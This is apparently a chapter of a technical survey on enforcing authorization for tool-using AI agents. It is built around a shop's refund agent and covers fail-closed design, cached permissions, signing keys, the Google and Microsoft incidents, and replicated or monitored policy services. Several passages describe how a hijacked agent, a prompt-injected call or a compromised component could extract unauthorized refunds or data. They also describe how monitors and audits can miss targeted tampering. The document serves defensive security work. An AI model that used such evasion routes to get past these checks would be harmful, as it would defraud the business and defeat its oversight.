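Zhu and Wang's system doesn't let an approval move from one route to another, even when the two descriptions match. The routes may use different software with different defaults, and the translators may have missed one of those defaults. If an agent gets approval for an action in a window, then tries to use it on the command line, the system cancels the approval and the agent has to request another. Like SecureClaw, the system also repeats the translation just before the action takes effect.

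The evaluation used a model with 12 kinds of action and five routes for each. The system rejected all 720 faults introduced into the translations before they had any effect. Of these, 600 left out a required field. Another test removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. The complete design handled all 1,732 scenarios correctly, while a shared policy applied to the common description got 292 wrong. Those failures included all 96 scenarios in which the agent switched routes after approval. The others involved a change in the data after approval, or a series of permitted steps that together leaked something.

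Zhu and Wang wrote the scenarios and the expected answers themselves, and they are keeping the code and data private, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Translation was also easy in the test because the requests were already divided into labelled fields. Real shell commands aren't divided this way, and Zhu and Wang recommend either replacing free-form commands with a limited set of structured operations or leaving them out of the protected system. Even for this small model, somebody would have to write and review 60 translators, then register every new route as the software changed.

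### Rejecting requests that disagree with themselves

When a request contains two conflicting versions of the same fact, the receiver can refuse it without working out which is right. The Model Context Protocol now requires this for calls sent over the web. Clients copy certain fields, such as the tool's name, from the message body into the headers so that gateways can direct traffic without opening the body. A tool's developer can also choose some arguments to copy. An attacker could put different values in the header and the body, so that a gateway applies a limit based on one while the server acts on the other.

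Any server that processes the body must compare the two and return an error if they differ. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, says the body remains the source of truth. Such checks often go wrong in how they compare values. Under the rule, servers should compare integers as numbers, so that 42 and 42.0 count as equal. Developers must not copy arguments of the general "number" type, which allows fractions, and integers must stay within the range that JavaScript can represent exactly.

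Older clients don't send these headers, and older servers don't compare them. A gateway that enforces limits based on headers is therefore supposed to reject calls that use an earlier version of the protocol, which will lock out some working software. The comparison proves only that the two copies agree. An injected instruction could have supplied both, so servers are supposed to check such values against the logged-in user's permissions under the protocol.

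Strict input checks can backfire when the two sides define a valid request differently. Oathpost's hook rejected numbers that it couldn't handle but the policy service could, and in one setting the rejection didn't stop the call. The shop should use one written definition of a valid refund for both sides. When the enforcer rejects a request as malformed, it should always refuse the action and send a record of the refusal to the audit log.

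### Testing the two sides against each other

Differential testing runs the same input through two programs that should behave alike and compares the results. Nobody has to work out the right answer for each case beforehand, so a computer can generate thousands of cases. Shaw's generated cases exposed the fault in the hook this way.

A useful test for the shop would send each sample refund through the enforcer and compare the query that reaches the policy service, field by field, with the agent's call. This would catch a missing destination. The test would also compare the instruction that reaches a dummy card processor with the approved refund, which would catch the sofa refund, where $9 was approved but $900 was paid. The samples should give every field a specific value at least once, because wildcards hid CrowdStrike's error, and should also leave out each optional field in turn. Shaw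 adds that the test should list the rules that can never take effect on a given route, so that nobody mistakes an untested rule for a working one.

These tests still miss a lot. Shaw made 149 small changes to the code of three of the enforcers, such as deleting a field or reversing a comparison, and ran Oathpost's original test suite on each altered version. The suite detected 76 of the changes, eight of them only because it compared more than the decisions. Some of the 73 it missed did not affect the program's behavior, but others did, including one that deleted the field recording whose authority the agent was acting on. No case in the original suite both used that field and could pass through the gateway or the proxy, though some of the generated cases did.

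Two programs with the same mistake will give the same wrong answer, as Shaw found when comparing two policy engines that shared some code. If the policy's author and the enforcer's developer both assumed amounts were in dollars, but the agent's developer meant cents, every comparison between the two sides would pass. The shop therefore also needs some test refunds for which a person has written down the correct result, including how much money should reach which card.

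## When the decision is missing or out of date

The network may drop the enforcer's query to the policy service, the service may return an error, or the answer may arrive after the enforcer has stopped waiting. A thin enforcer has no refund rules, so it can't make the missing decision itself. It can retry the query, hold the action in a queue, refuse it, let it run, or reuse an earlier decision.

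Retrying helps with brief faults. Shaw (2026) explains in *No Decision Without a Record* that the client library of Oathpost, the control system from the four-enforcer test, waits two seconds for an answer. It retries at most twice, after random delays, and only if the connection failed or the policy service returned an error. It doesn't retry after a timeout, because the service may already have recorded a decision. If the retries fail, the enforcer needs a rule for what to do next.

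Existing systems differ in what they do when no decision arrives. *Faramesh* never treats a crash, a timeout or a lost connection as permission. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which screens coding agents' prompts for sensitive data, blocks a prompt if its classifier takes more than ten seconds or returns an answer it can't interpret, because leaked data can't be recovered, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, can send each proposed tool call to an outside security service. By default, the tool runs if the service doesn't return a decision within one second, though an administrator can choose to block it. Microsoft offers this check in addition to built-in protections. The shop's refund rules have no such backup, so the shop would lose much more by allowing refunds when no decision arrives.

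### Choosing by type of action

Suppose the policy service would refuse a fraction p of calls, running a forbidden call costs H, and blocking a legitimate call costs D. Failing open then costs pH per call on average, and failing closed costs (1 − p)D. If 1% of refund requests are forbidden and each would lose the shop $150, failing open costs $1.50 per request. If delaying a legitimate refund costs the shop $1 in staff time and goodwill, failing closed costs $0.99 per request.

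However, the everyday value of p is too low to use during an outage. A hijacked agent that normally stops after a refusal can keep going when its requests are not refused, and an attacker may be able to cause the outage.

The case for failing open is strongest for lookups, since they don't change any data. An unchecked look at stock levels does no harm. If the agent can't tell customers where their parcels are, the shop gets hundreds of emails. But *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that withdrawing access doesn't recall information somebody has already received. A tool that returns home addresses should therefore fail closed.

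Failing open is reasonable for reversible changes if the enforcer saves the old value and somebody reviews the changes afterwards. The shop could let an agent edit a delivery note this way. But many changes are reversible only for a while. For example, an employee can correct a delivery address only until the parcel leaves the warehouse.

Irreversible changes should normally fail closed. The shop can pay a delayed refund tomorrow, but it may never recover money sent to the wrong card. Actions that prevent harm are the exception. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a guard for robots controlled by language models, refuses ordinary actions it can't check, but it can authorize a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip or asking a person for help. A separate policy limits when the robot may use them.

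One setting for everything gets some of these cases wrong. Failing closed everywhere could leave a robot unable to let go of someone's hand, and failing open everywhere would let an agent pay refunds without checking the card. Oathpost has one setting for each role, the identity under which an agent acts, so an agent that both tracks parcels and pays refunds would need two roles. Tracekit, a logging system that Shaw discusses, sets the behaviour by class of tool, which would suit the shop better. Either way, a developer must classify the tools in advance, and the agent must not be able to change the classification.

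### The Google Cloud outage

On June 12, 2025, a service that checks requests to Google's APIs crashed worldwide. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report. It was published by Ventrata, a Google customer whose online checkout also failed.

Google's Service Control helps ensure that each request is authorized and within its quota, the limit on a customer's use. On May 29, Google added code for extra quota checks and released it region by region. The new code ran only for a certain kind of policy, and none existed during the release, so the gradual rollout didn't test it. The code also couldn't handle missing values.

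At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database. Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, tried to use a value that wasn't there, and crashed. It restarted, read the same data and crashed again.

Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within forty. Recovery took up to two hours and forty minutes in one large region, us-central1, where the restarting programs all queried the database at once and overloaded it. Google (2025) listed dozens of affected products, including the one that manages customers' identities and permissions.

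Google's policy service should have run a form check on its own inputs, rejected the policy with blank fields, and kept using the previous one. The shop's policy service should do the same, because a person can leave a field blank in a policy as easily as an agent can in a refund. Google also promised to roll out such data gradually, with time to detect problems. A gradual rollout conflicts with the need to withdraw permissions quickly. The shop could release new rules slowly but send withdrawals immediately as a plain list of identifiers, which is much easier to validate.

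Google's other planned remedy was to divide Service Control into isolated parts and make it fail open, so that it could still serve requests when a check failed. This makes sense for quotas, because if a quota check stops for forty minutes, some customers use more than their share, and Google can deal with that later.

The same remedy would be a mistake for refunds. An agent making five calls a second would make 12,000 unchecked calls in forty minutes, and the shop couldn't rely on getting an alert in time to stop it. Google posted its first public incident report about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down the infrastructure for its status page. Some customers' monitoring also failed because it ran on Google Cloud. The shop should still copy the idea of isolating parts, so that a broken gift-card rule stops only gift-card refunds.

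A similar failure affected AI models directly in February 2026. Google Cloud (2026) reported that a configuration change had disrupted the safety filter for all its Gemini models. Customers received more errors than usual for nearly two hours.

### When "allow" means that no policy matched

A policy service can also return an approval without having applied any rules. Arcjet sells a service that checks agents' actions against policies which a security team can change without touching the application. The application sends a label with each call, such as `refund.issued`, and the label selects the policy. Arcjet's *Policy contract* warns that even a valid label can return `ALLOW` when no published policy matches it. For an action that depends on a remote policy, the application should therefore wait for two things:

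```
decision       = ALLOW
policy status  = APPLIED
```

Suppose a developer at the shop types `refunds.issued` by mistake, or somebody forgets to publish the policy. An enforcer that looks only for `ALLOW` would then pay every refund, including forbidden ones, and tests with legitimate refunds would still pass.

XACML avoids this confusion by returning NotApplicable when no policy applies. A team that uses AuthZEN should set the policy service to return false when no rule matches. Arcjet poses a related risk because its new rules start in a dry-run mode, which records each rule's decision but blocks nothing until somebody switches the rule on.

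### Cached decisions and withdrawn permission

An enforcer that caches decisions can keep working through a short outage and respond faster the rest of the time, but it may act on permission that somebody has since withdrawn. If an agent makes r calls a second and the enforcer caches an approval for T seconds, up to rT calls can run after the withdrawal. With five calls a second and a 60-second cache, that is 300 calls. If each call were a $150 refund, the shop could pay out $45,000. The average would be half that if withdrawals came at random moments during the 60 seconds.

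A five-second cache reduces the maximum to 25 calls, but the enforcer then queries the policy service twelve times a minute instead of once. With no cache, it queries the service 300 times a minute.

These figures are based on a cached approval that covers many calls, such as "this agent may issue refunds". *Faramesh* allows a cached decision to be reused only when the action, the policy and the state of the system are all the same as before. This helps when an agent reads the same record repeatedly. It rarely helps with refunds, because each new refund needs a new decision and an exact repeat is probably a mistake.

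The policy service can also notify enforcers when somebody withdraws a permission, but the message may not get through. In Racioppi's Mandato, a system of signed mandates, the enforcer keeps working through a brief interruption but refuses calls once its information about withdrawals is older than a set limit. At the agent's usual rate, a ten-second limit would allow at most 50 calls after a withdrawal, even if the network failed at the worst moment.

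Expiry times on credentials only partly prevent the use of outdated permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a token can still be valid after its task has ended. But people who are asked to reapprove too often tire of it and grant broad permission instead.

SecureClaw uses version numbers to catch a changed order, but these don't show whether a permission has been withdrawn. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) therefore also gives each grant a version number for the permission, and refuses the call if either version number is out of date.

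Authorization may also be withdrawn while a refund is under way. If the enforcer hasn't contacted the card processor, it can stop. If it has sent the request but lost the reply, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends recording the authorization for the request and noting that the refund's outcome is unknown, so that later decisions can account for a refund that may have happened.

### Zanzibar and the "new enemy" problem

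Old permission data can do more harm when something else has changed in the meantime. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues explain this in *Zanzibar* (2019), which describes the system that stores and checks permissions for Google Drive, YouTube and other Google services. Zanzibar keeps copies of its data in dozens of places, and some copies may be slightly behind. One version of what they call the "new enemy" problem goes like this:

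1. Alice removes Bob from the list of people who may read a document.
2. Alice asks Charlie to add new material to the document.
3. Bob opens the document, and a server with an old copy of the list lets him read the new material.

Applying the old list to the new text reveals what Alice wanted to keep from Bob. The same mistake with the earlier text reveals little, because he could already read it.

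Zanzibar prevents this with a consistency token, which Google calls a zookie. When Charlie saves the new material, the document service checks his permission against the latest data and receives a token that encodes the time of the check. It stores the token together with the new text. When Bob tries to read that text, the service sends the token back, and Zanzibar must use permission data at least as recent as the token. In symbols:

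```
T(Bob removed)  <  T(new text)  ≤  T(data used for Bob's check)
```

The data used for the check on Bob therefore includes his removal. This depends on timestamps that preserve the order of cause and effect, which Google's Spanner database provides.

Always using the latest data would also work, but it would require slow communication between distant data centres. Tokens let Zanzibar answer most checks from a nearby copy. Checks with tokens more than ten seconds old, which it can usually answer locally, were about a hundred times as common as checks with newer tokens. SpiceDB, a permissions database from AuthZed, offers similar tokens and a mode that always uses the latest data. AuthZed warns that this mode, which bypasses the cache, slows responses dramatically.

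The shop could use tokens for a folder of supplier prices. Suppose a manager withdraws an agent's access and then uploads a new price list. With a 60-second cache, the agent could still read the new list. If the list carries a token, the enforcer can ignore any cached approval older than the token and query the policy service again. The agent could still read the old prices until its approval expired.

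When a user wants to edit content, Zanzibar checks permission against the latest data rather than an older snapshot. The shop could likewise request a fresh decision for every refund, while using cached decisions for some lookups.

### Different versions on the two sides

The policy service and the enforcer can have different versions of the rules or the tool's schema even when each is up to date by its own records. A single policy service may also have several versions at once, because it runs on many servers. Zanzibar picks one point in time for each request, and every server handling the request uses the configuration from that time.

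Oathpost's policy service relies on a separate rules engine. After a crash, the engine restarts with no policy loaded. The service compares policy versions before each decision. In Shaw's tests, decisions resumed about a second after the engine restarted, probably because this comparison made the service reload the policy.

Arcjet's enforcer keeps a local copy of part of the policy and checks for a new version every five minutes. If the local version doesn't match the service's, the enforcer refreshes it, evaluates the call again and retries once.

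Renaming a field is riskier. Suppose the shop's policy author renames `destination` to `refund_card`, but the enforcers still send `destination`. Arcjet ignores fields the policy doesn't declare and returns a warning, so that a rename doesn't block every application. The rule about the card then has no effect. The warning goes to the application's developers and doesn't appear in the console where people edit policies. If the author marks `refund_card` as required, calls without it fail closed as long as the policy has live rules.

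The shop can avoid both outcomes by first updating every enforcer to send the new field along with the old one, and only then publishing the rule that requires it. Each query should also include the schema version, so the policy service can reject any query whose version it doesn't recognise.

### Refusing actions that the service cannot record

The shop also needs a record of each decision, in case somebody later asks who authorized a refund. Many systems return the decision first and write the record afterwards, so a crash in between can leave a refund with no record. In Oathpost, the policy service saves the record to a database before it answers. If the save fails, the service returns an error instead of a decision, and an enforcer set to fail closed refuses the call.

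Shaw tested whether this works when parts of the system fail. The main property was that for every decision a client receives, the log contains exactly one record, with the same request and outcome. The log is a hash chain, in which each record includes a code computed from the previous record, so altering an old record breaks the chain. But a chain that has lost its newest records still looks valid, so Shaw compared the log with a separate list of what each client had received.

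The test used 13 kinds of fault, including crashed databases, lost connections and full storage. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, no decision that reached a client was missing from the log. Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed each record before writing it to disk. With this change, crashes lost seven decisions over five runs, but every chain still passed its own checks. This shows that comparing the clients' decisions with the log could detect losses, and that the guarantee depends on that setting.

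The policy service logs its decisions but not whether the actions ran. In the main test, 4,548 decisions arrived after the client library's two-second limit, when an enforcer set to fail closed would already have blocked the call. The log could then show an approval for a refund that the shop never paid, so an auditor would need to compare the log with the card processor's records. Shaw suggests sending the deadline with each query so that the policy service can leave late decisions out of the log, but has not tested this.

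At low load, the policy service took 29 milliseconds per decision and spent 13 of them, about 45%, saving the record. One customer organisation could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second while 99% of answers arrived within half a second. That is enough for eleven agents making five calls a second each. Distance from the database matters a lot, because each organisation's records must be saved one at a time. With an added delay of 50 milliseconds in each direction, only 12% of the fail-closed requests sent during the fault received a decision. When the storage filled up, the service soon refused everything.

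Shaw built both Oathpost and the test, and ran everything on one laptop, so the speeds may be quite different elsewhere. The test covered crashes of the database program but not power cuts. For the shop's refunds, 13 milliseconds is a small delay for a reliable record. For parcel lookups, the shop could write the record after the lookup and accept that a crash might lose a few records.

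## What follows when one side is compromised

The shop's enforcer only checks the form of each refund, confirms that it has a fresh approval for exactly that refund, and pays. If an attacker takes over one component of the shop's system while the others keep working as designed, how much the attacker gains depends mostly on which component they control.

### The agent runtime

An attacker who controls the runtime can write any tool call for any customer whose session the runtime is serving. The policy service will still refuse a refund to card-77, and request binding keeps the attacker from altering or reusing an approval. *SecureClaw* has a table of which guarantees fail when an attacker controls each part of the system. The design is meant to withstand the compromise of only one part, the runtime.

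The attacker can still request anything the policy allows. For example, they could request refunds on all recent orders from customers who are online. The money would go back to the cards used for payment, so the attacker would profit only from their own orders, but the shop would have given away the goods.

The attacker can also read whatever the runtime reads, and binding doesn't prevent this. SecureClaw therefore uses a gateway that keeps sensitive values in a protected store and gives the runtime a reference number and a short summary instead. On 496 attacked scenarios from AgentLeak, a benchmark for data leaks, an agent without a defence leaked data in 94% and one with SecureClaw in 3.2%. An agent with Faramesh, which checks actions but doesn't hide data from the runtime, leaked as often as the agent without a defence. SecureClaw's summaries can still include up to 512 characters of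 a text field, so a secret near the start of an email may reach the runtime.

### The link between the two sides

An attacker on the network between the enforcer and the policy service could try to change a refusal into an approval. TLS prevents this on a direct connection, but not at a compromised proxy. Binding protects both the query and the reply. If the attacker changes the query to describe a harmless refund, the approval will cover only that refund, and the enforcer will refuse to pay any other.

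The attacker can still hold messages back, which requires no forgery. This stops all refunds if the enforcer fails closed and lets them all through if it fails open.

### The policy service

An attacker who controls the policy service can approve any refund that passes the form check. The service can't start a refund, but anyone can open a chat with the support agent. Suppose an accomplice asks for $5,000 on a $20 order, payable to card-77, and the service approves it. The approval passes every check, so the enforcer pays. Binding can't help, because it only shows that the policy service approved this exact refund. To cap the loss, the enforcer would need its own local limit.

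*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) calls a checkpoint with this weakness an "upstream-satisfied boundary", meaning that another party can supply everything the checkpoint needs to approve a request. One example is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds a signing key and signs on request. If the device accepts any request with the right credentials and approvals, and the client controls all of those, then the device adds no condition of its own, however good the hardware is. Adding one necessary condition that the client doesn't control fixes the problem.

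The thin enforcer is in the same position relative to the policy service, which is easy to miss when counting components. Wu and colleagues also work out the smallest groups of parties that can together cause an action. For the signing device, that group is the client and the device in both versions, because the device always has to produce the signature. A shop that counted the parties needed for a refund would likewise find both a policy service and an enforcer, and could overlook that the enforcer always obeys the policy service.

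### The people who can change the rules

An attacker who can log in as somebody who edits the policy service's rules may not need to break into the service itself. They could change the refund rule from "only to the card that paid" to "any card on file", add a card to their own customer account and collect some refunds. They could then change the rule back, and the policy service and the enforcer would have worked correctly throughout.

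Wu and colleagues separate the power to decide under the current rules from the power to change them. They treat a change of rules as a possible opening step of every later action that it makes possible:

```
old rules  --(edit)-->  new rules  --(request, approval)-->  refund
```

Anyone who controls a step needed for a refund counts as one of the parties behind it, even if they made an edit to that step weeks earlier. The same reasoning applies to software updates, password recovery and emergency overrides. In one worked example, a signing appliance normally needs one party to send the command and another to control the final check, but an administrator who can install maintenance firmware can produce the same signature alone.

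Wu, Wang and Zhang, who work for the security company Havenlon, also analysed a model of Havenlon's protocol. In that model, the ordinary route to an action needs five separately controlled parties, but replacing a certificate opens a route that needs only three. These results come from models, not tests of working systems, and could miss any route the models leave out.

The shop's list of routes should therefore include everyone who can publish a rule, restore an old version or reset a policy editor's password. Requiring two people to approve each rule change helps only if nobody can act as both. In another of the paper's examples, a payment needs approval from two of three managers, but one identity department can recover all three managers' credentials and so supply both approvals.

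### Stolen signing keys

An attacker who steals the key that authenticates approvals can forge them without compromising the policy service. SecureClaw uses a separate key for digests, but the attacker doesn't need it, because in the published protocol a refusal also contains the digest of the refund it refuses. A hostile runtime could request a $150 refund to card-77, receive the refusal, change the decision to "allow" and compute a new authentication code with the stolen key. A thief with only the digest key could test guesses about the amount and card behind a digest, but could not approve a refund.

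The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the report of a US government inquiry, describes how hackers used a stolen key to break into Microsoft's email service in 2023. The hackers were known as Storm-0558, and investigators linked them to the Chinese government. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

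The attackers had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. Microsoft's business customers used a separate identity system with its own keys, so tokens signed with the consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. But at customers' request, Microsoft had set up a single place where software could look up the current keys of both systems. It didn't adequately update the software libraries that check tokens, so the libraries didn't distinguish between the two kinds of key. The business mail service checked that the signature was valid, but not that the key was allowed to sign tokens for business accounts.

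The key should also have been out of use by then, because Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But the company replaced its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. It had no automatic alert for old keys. Microsoft considered 46 hypotheses about the theft, but by March 2024 it still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

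The shop could make the same mistake with two policy services, one for parcel lookups and one for refunds. If the enforcer kept both services' public keys on one trusted list, a thief with the lookup service's private key could approve refunds. Binding wouldn't stop this, because the thief would sign each approval for the exact refund they wanted. The enforcer should record which tools each key may approve and when the key expires.

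Microsoft learned of the intrusion from a customer, the State Department, whose staff had written their own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", using a mailbox access log available only with a premium licence. Microsoft found no sign of a break-in at its identity system, and that system had never issued the forged tokens. The shop could therefore check whether every approval an enforcer accepts has a matching entry in the policy service's log, since a forged approval won't have one. The comparison works best if the service saves each decision before sending it, as Shaw's Oathpost does.

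### The enforcer

An attacker who controls the enforcer has the payment key and can refund any order to any card the processor will accept, without asking the policy service for approval. The digests and signatures offer no protection, because the enforcer is the component that checks them. According to *SecureClaw*, authorization then "fails completely", and protected data may also leak, since the enforcer turns reference numbers back into real values.

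In SecureClaw, a compromised gateway could falsify the queries it prepares, for example by labelling cust-310's request as coming from cust-522. The digest would still match, because the enforcer would receive the same false name. In the shop, the enforcer writes the query itself, so an attacker who controls the enforcer could also falsify queries, though they would have little need to.

The policy service's log would show nothing unusual, but the card processor's records would show the payments. The shop should therefore compare the two often and use the most restricted payment key the processor offers.

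Binding protects an approval while other components carry it, but it doesn't constrain whoever creates the approval or the enforcer that is supposed to check it.

| What the attacker controls | What they gain with a thin enforcer | Does request binding help? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | Unwanted refunds that the policy allows; any data the runtime can read | Yes, against altered or reused approvals |
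| Link | Delays and blocked refunds; unchecked refunds if the enforcer fails open | Yes, against altered messages, but not against blocked ones |
| Policy service | Approval of any well-formed refund to any card | No |
| A policy editor's account | The same, once they have changed the rules | No |
| Key that authenticates approvals | Forged approvals for any well-formed refund | No |
| Enforcer | Any refund the payment key allows, with no approval | No |

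Keeping the enforcer small probably makes it harder to break into. The policy service is a larger target because its rules are more complicated, it uses data from several sources, and people can change it often. If the enforcer is small, a break-in at the policy service harms the shop nearly as much as losing the payment key.

The table also assumes that the attacker controls only one component. Wu and colleagues count components as a single party if the same people administer them, update them or hold their keys. They compare two versions of a money-transfer agent that have the same components. A party that controls all of them can move the money alone, but if a second party administers the final check and its updates, neither can. If one cloud administrator's account can change both the shop's policy service and its enforcer, an attacker who steals that account's password controls both.

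### Replicating, monitoring and auditing the policy service

*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested defences against a dishonest policy service. The tests used SAGA, a system that controls which AI agents may contact each other. SAGA's central service, the Provider, keeps a register of users and their agents. When one agent requests contact with another, the Provider checks the rules set by the second agent's owner. If the rules allow the contact, the Provider issues a one-time key for it.

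A dishonest Provider can do six kinds of harm. It can shut out legitimate users, admit agents with no identifiable person behind them, leak private data, stop owners from managing their agents, allow forbidden contacts, or block permitted ones. Laws and colleagues carried out 16 attacks covering all six. Interference with management could be especially hard to notice. If an owner revokes a rogue agent, or a manager withdraws an agent's permission to issue refunds, the Provider could confirm the change without making it.

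Full replication runs several copies of the service and acts only when enough of them agree. Tolerating f crashed copies requires 2f + 1 copies in total. Tolerating f dishonest copies requires 3f + 1, so four copies can tolerate one dishonest copy and seven can tolerate two. The copies also need to exchange many more messages. Within those limits, replication prevents dishonest copies from changing a decision, but a single dishonest copy can still leak the data it holds.

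A separate monitoring program, outside the attacker's control, records every request and response. It uses the stored rules to work out what each response should have been and raises an alarm if the actual response differs. In the tests, the monitor allowed 100 milliseconds for matching records to arrive and detected every attack. As a shortcut, the test monitor queried the database instead of reading its files from the disk, so a compromised database could have sent it false data.

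In the shop, the monitor might raise the alarm just after a bad refund had been paid. If the enforcer waited for the monitor's result before paying, the check would prevent bad refunds instead of only detecting them. But the monitor would then be a second policy service, and refunds would stop whenever it failed.

Auditing needs no access to the inside of the service. A user sends test requests with known answers, such as an attempt to contact a forbidden agent, and checks what comes back. Suppose the service mishandles a fraction α of requests. A round has m tests, and each test detects mishandling with probability q. The chance that a round detects the attack is

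```
s = 1 − (1 − αq)^m
```

If rounds are δ seconds apart and each has probability s of detecting the tampering, detection takes δ/s seconds on average. In the experiment, the Provider mishandled 30% of requests and the auditor ran three effective tests every 15 seconds, which gives an average of about 23 seconds. An attacker who tampered with one request in a thousand would go undetected for about 83 minutes on average. At five refunds a second, about 25 bad refunds would go through in that time.

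The formula assumes that the attacker treats test requests like any others. Laws and colleagues explain how auditors can disguise themselves as ordinary users, but the attacker may not need to identify the auditors. The compromised policy service could approve forbidden refunds to card-77 and handle everything else correctly, in which case test refunds to other cards would never reveal the problem.

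The hybrid design divides users and agents among separate parts of the service. The most sensitive get full replication, and the others get monitoring.

| Defence | Measured cost | Prevents or detects false decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Full replication | About 1% of normal throughput | Prevents them, if few enough copies are dishonest |
| Monitoring | About 95% of normal throughput | Detects them after a short delay |
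| Auditing | About 85% of normal throughput | Detects them eventually, if they affect the test requests |
| Hybrid | About twice the normal delay on average, with one part in ten replicated | Prevents them in the replicated part and detects them elsewhere |

The throughput figures are for the most common kind of request. How much auditing reduces throughput depends on its share of traffic, which was a quarter in this test. The 1% figure for full replication may be somewhat pessimistic, because the replicated version used a different database product from the ordinary one. Both versions replicated only the database, not the program that makes the decisions.

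Full replication also looks more practical when judged by delay. For agents and servers spread across three continents, Laws and colleagues put the Provider's share of the delay at about 2.5 seconds with full replication and 0.3 seconds without it. The language models took 8 to 34 seconds. The hybrid averaged 0.6 seconds, but agents in its replicated part would still wait 2.5 seconds. The hybrid would suit the shop, because a refund can easily wait that long, and the far more frequent parcel lookups could use the monitored part.

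### Requiring several approvals

The shop could also run several policy services that decide separately, and have the enforcer count their approvals. Nazir, Rehmani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points*, built a system of this kind, SPEAR-Q, and tested it with requests for medical records. Each of N nodes checks a request against the access rules and its own information about the situation, the patient's consent and the user's risk score. It then signs its conclusion. A verifier checks the signatures and permits access only if a strict majority of all the nodes approved:

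```
Q = ⌊N/2⌋ + 1
```

A permit needs approval from Q nodes, which is two out of three or four out of seven. An attacker who controls fewer than Q nodes can't produce a permit alone. That protection is no longer guaranteed if the attacker controls Q or more, and the number of approvals doesn't show which nodes are dishonest. Q stays the same when nodes don't answer, so the system refuses access if fewer than Q can respond.

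The guarantee covers only what the compromised nodes can do by themselves. An attacker who controls one node of three needs just one mistake by an honest node, such as relying on an outdated record of consent.

Nazir and colleagues tested this with false approvals that had valid signatures. The system never released a record with fewer than Q of them, which mainly shows that the program counts approvals correctly. On separate physical machines, a single request took 20 milliseconds with three nodes and 30 with seven. With 100 requests at once, the average rose to 0.8 seconds with three nodes and 1.7 with seven. The three-node system handled at most 142 requests a second and the seven-node system 82, both of which are plenty for a shop's refunds.

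A decision can be split between two services without requiring both to approve it. SecureClaw has an optional version in which two evaluators jointly compute each decision, and neither learns the details of the request as long as both follow the protocol. But one malicious evaluator can submit a wrong share with a valid authentication code, and the system can then no longer guarantee authorization, even if the other evaluator is honest. A shop that adopted this version would have to protect two machines instead of one. Policy checks also took 149 milliseconds on average instead of 15.

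With a quorum, the shop might run three policy services and pay a refund only after two of them approve the same digest. If an attacker had a 1% chance of controlling each service, independently of the others, the chance of controlling at least two would be about 0.03%. This calculation fails if one administrator's account can change all three services, because anyone who steals that account controls all the approvals.

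SPEAR-Q also assumes that whoever signs the access rules is honest, and that the verifier that counts the approvals and the system that holds the records are not compromised. In the shop, a dishonest policy editor could still get all three services to approve a refund to card-77. The enforcer would both count the approvals and hold the payment key, so an attacker who controlled it could skip the count.

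## Whether the local side should also decide

With a thin enforcer, a break-in at the policy service exposes nearly everything the payment key can reach. The shop could reduce the damage by letting the enforcer refuse some refunds by itself. The shop would then have to choose how much of the refund policy to put in the enforcer.

### Three designs

The best argument for keeping the enforcer thin is that it holds the payment key, so a bug in it can release money. Extra code is riskier there than almost anywhere else. A thin enforcer is short enough for one person to review, and it has no second copy of the rules that can fall out of date. If the shop worries about a break-in at the policy service, it can replicate or monitor that service without changing the enforcer.

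The opposite design gives the enforcer a full copy of the policy. The enforcer looks up the order, evaluates the rules with its own software, and pays only if both it and the policy service approve the payment. An attacker who controlled the policy service still couldn't send $150 to card-77, because the enforcer would find that another card had paid for the order. The separate evaluation could also catch bugs in the policy service's software. But the enforcer would need access to every record the rules mention, and it would become about as complicated as the service it was checking.

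An enforcer with a few local limits falls between the two. A typical limit is a maximum total for each day's refunds. If the policy service approved forbidden refunds, many would still go through, but the limit would cap their total cost. These limits need little code and seldom change, and the enforcer already tracks how much it has paid.

### Combining the two decisions

With either a full copy or local limits, the enforcer should run an action only if both sides permit it:

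```
allowed actions = (allowed by policy service) ∩ (allowed by enforcer)
```

The symbol ∩ means the actions that appear in both sets, so each side can narrow what the other permits but can't widen it. If an attacker makes the policy service approve everything, the enforcer's own rules still apply. If somebody sets a local limit too high, the shop is no worse off than with a thin enforcer, as long as the extra code is sound.

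In the router framework from 2000, by contrast, the remote side could override a local decision. The narrowing rule also forbids the enforcer from approving small refunds alone while the policy service is down. Otherwise, the shop would pay some refunds that only one side had permitted, and an attacker who could cause an outage would only have to get past the enforcer.

### A limit of $2,000 a day

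Suppose the shop pays $1,400 in refunds on its busiest normal day and sets a local daily limit of $2,000. Before each payment, the enforcer adds the amount to the day's total. If the result is more than $2,000, it refuses the refund and leaves the total unchanged.

Now suppose an attacker takes over the policy service, and an accomplice requests repeated $150 refunds to card-77. The enforcer pays thirteen of them, a total of $1,950, and refuses the fourteenth. At five refunds a second, the attack ends in less than three seconds. At the same rate, a thin enforcer would pay out $45,000 in the first minute.

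The guarantee is only as good as the enforcer's count, which can go wrong in several ways:

- **Simultaneous refunds.** Two refunds that arrive together could both read the old total. The enforcer must check and update the total in one step, before it pays.
- **Restarts.** If the total is only in memory, a crash resets it to zero.
- **Several enforcers.** Ten enforcers with separate counts can pay out $20,000 a day. The shop can give each a limit of $200 or have them share a counter outside the policy service.
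- **Midnight.** An attacker can take $2,000 just before midnight and $2,000 just after. A total for the previous 24 hours avoids this.
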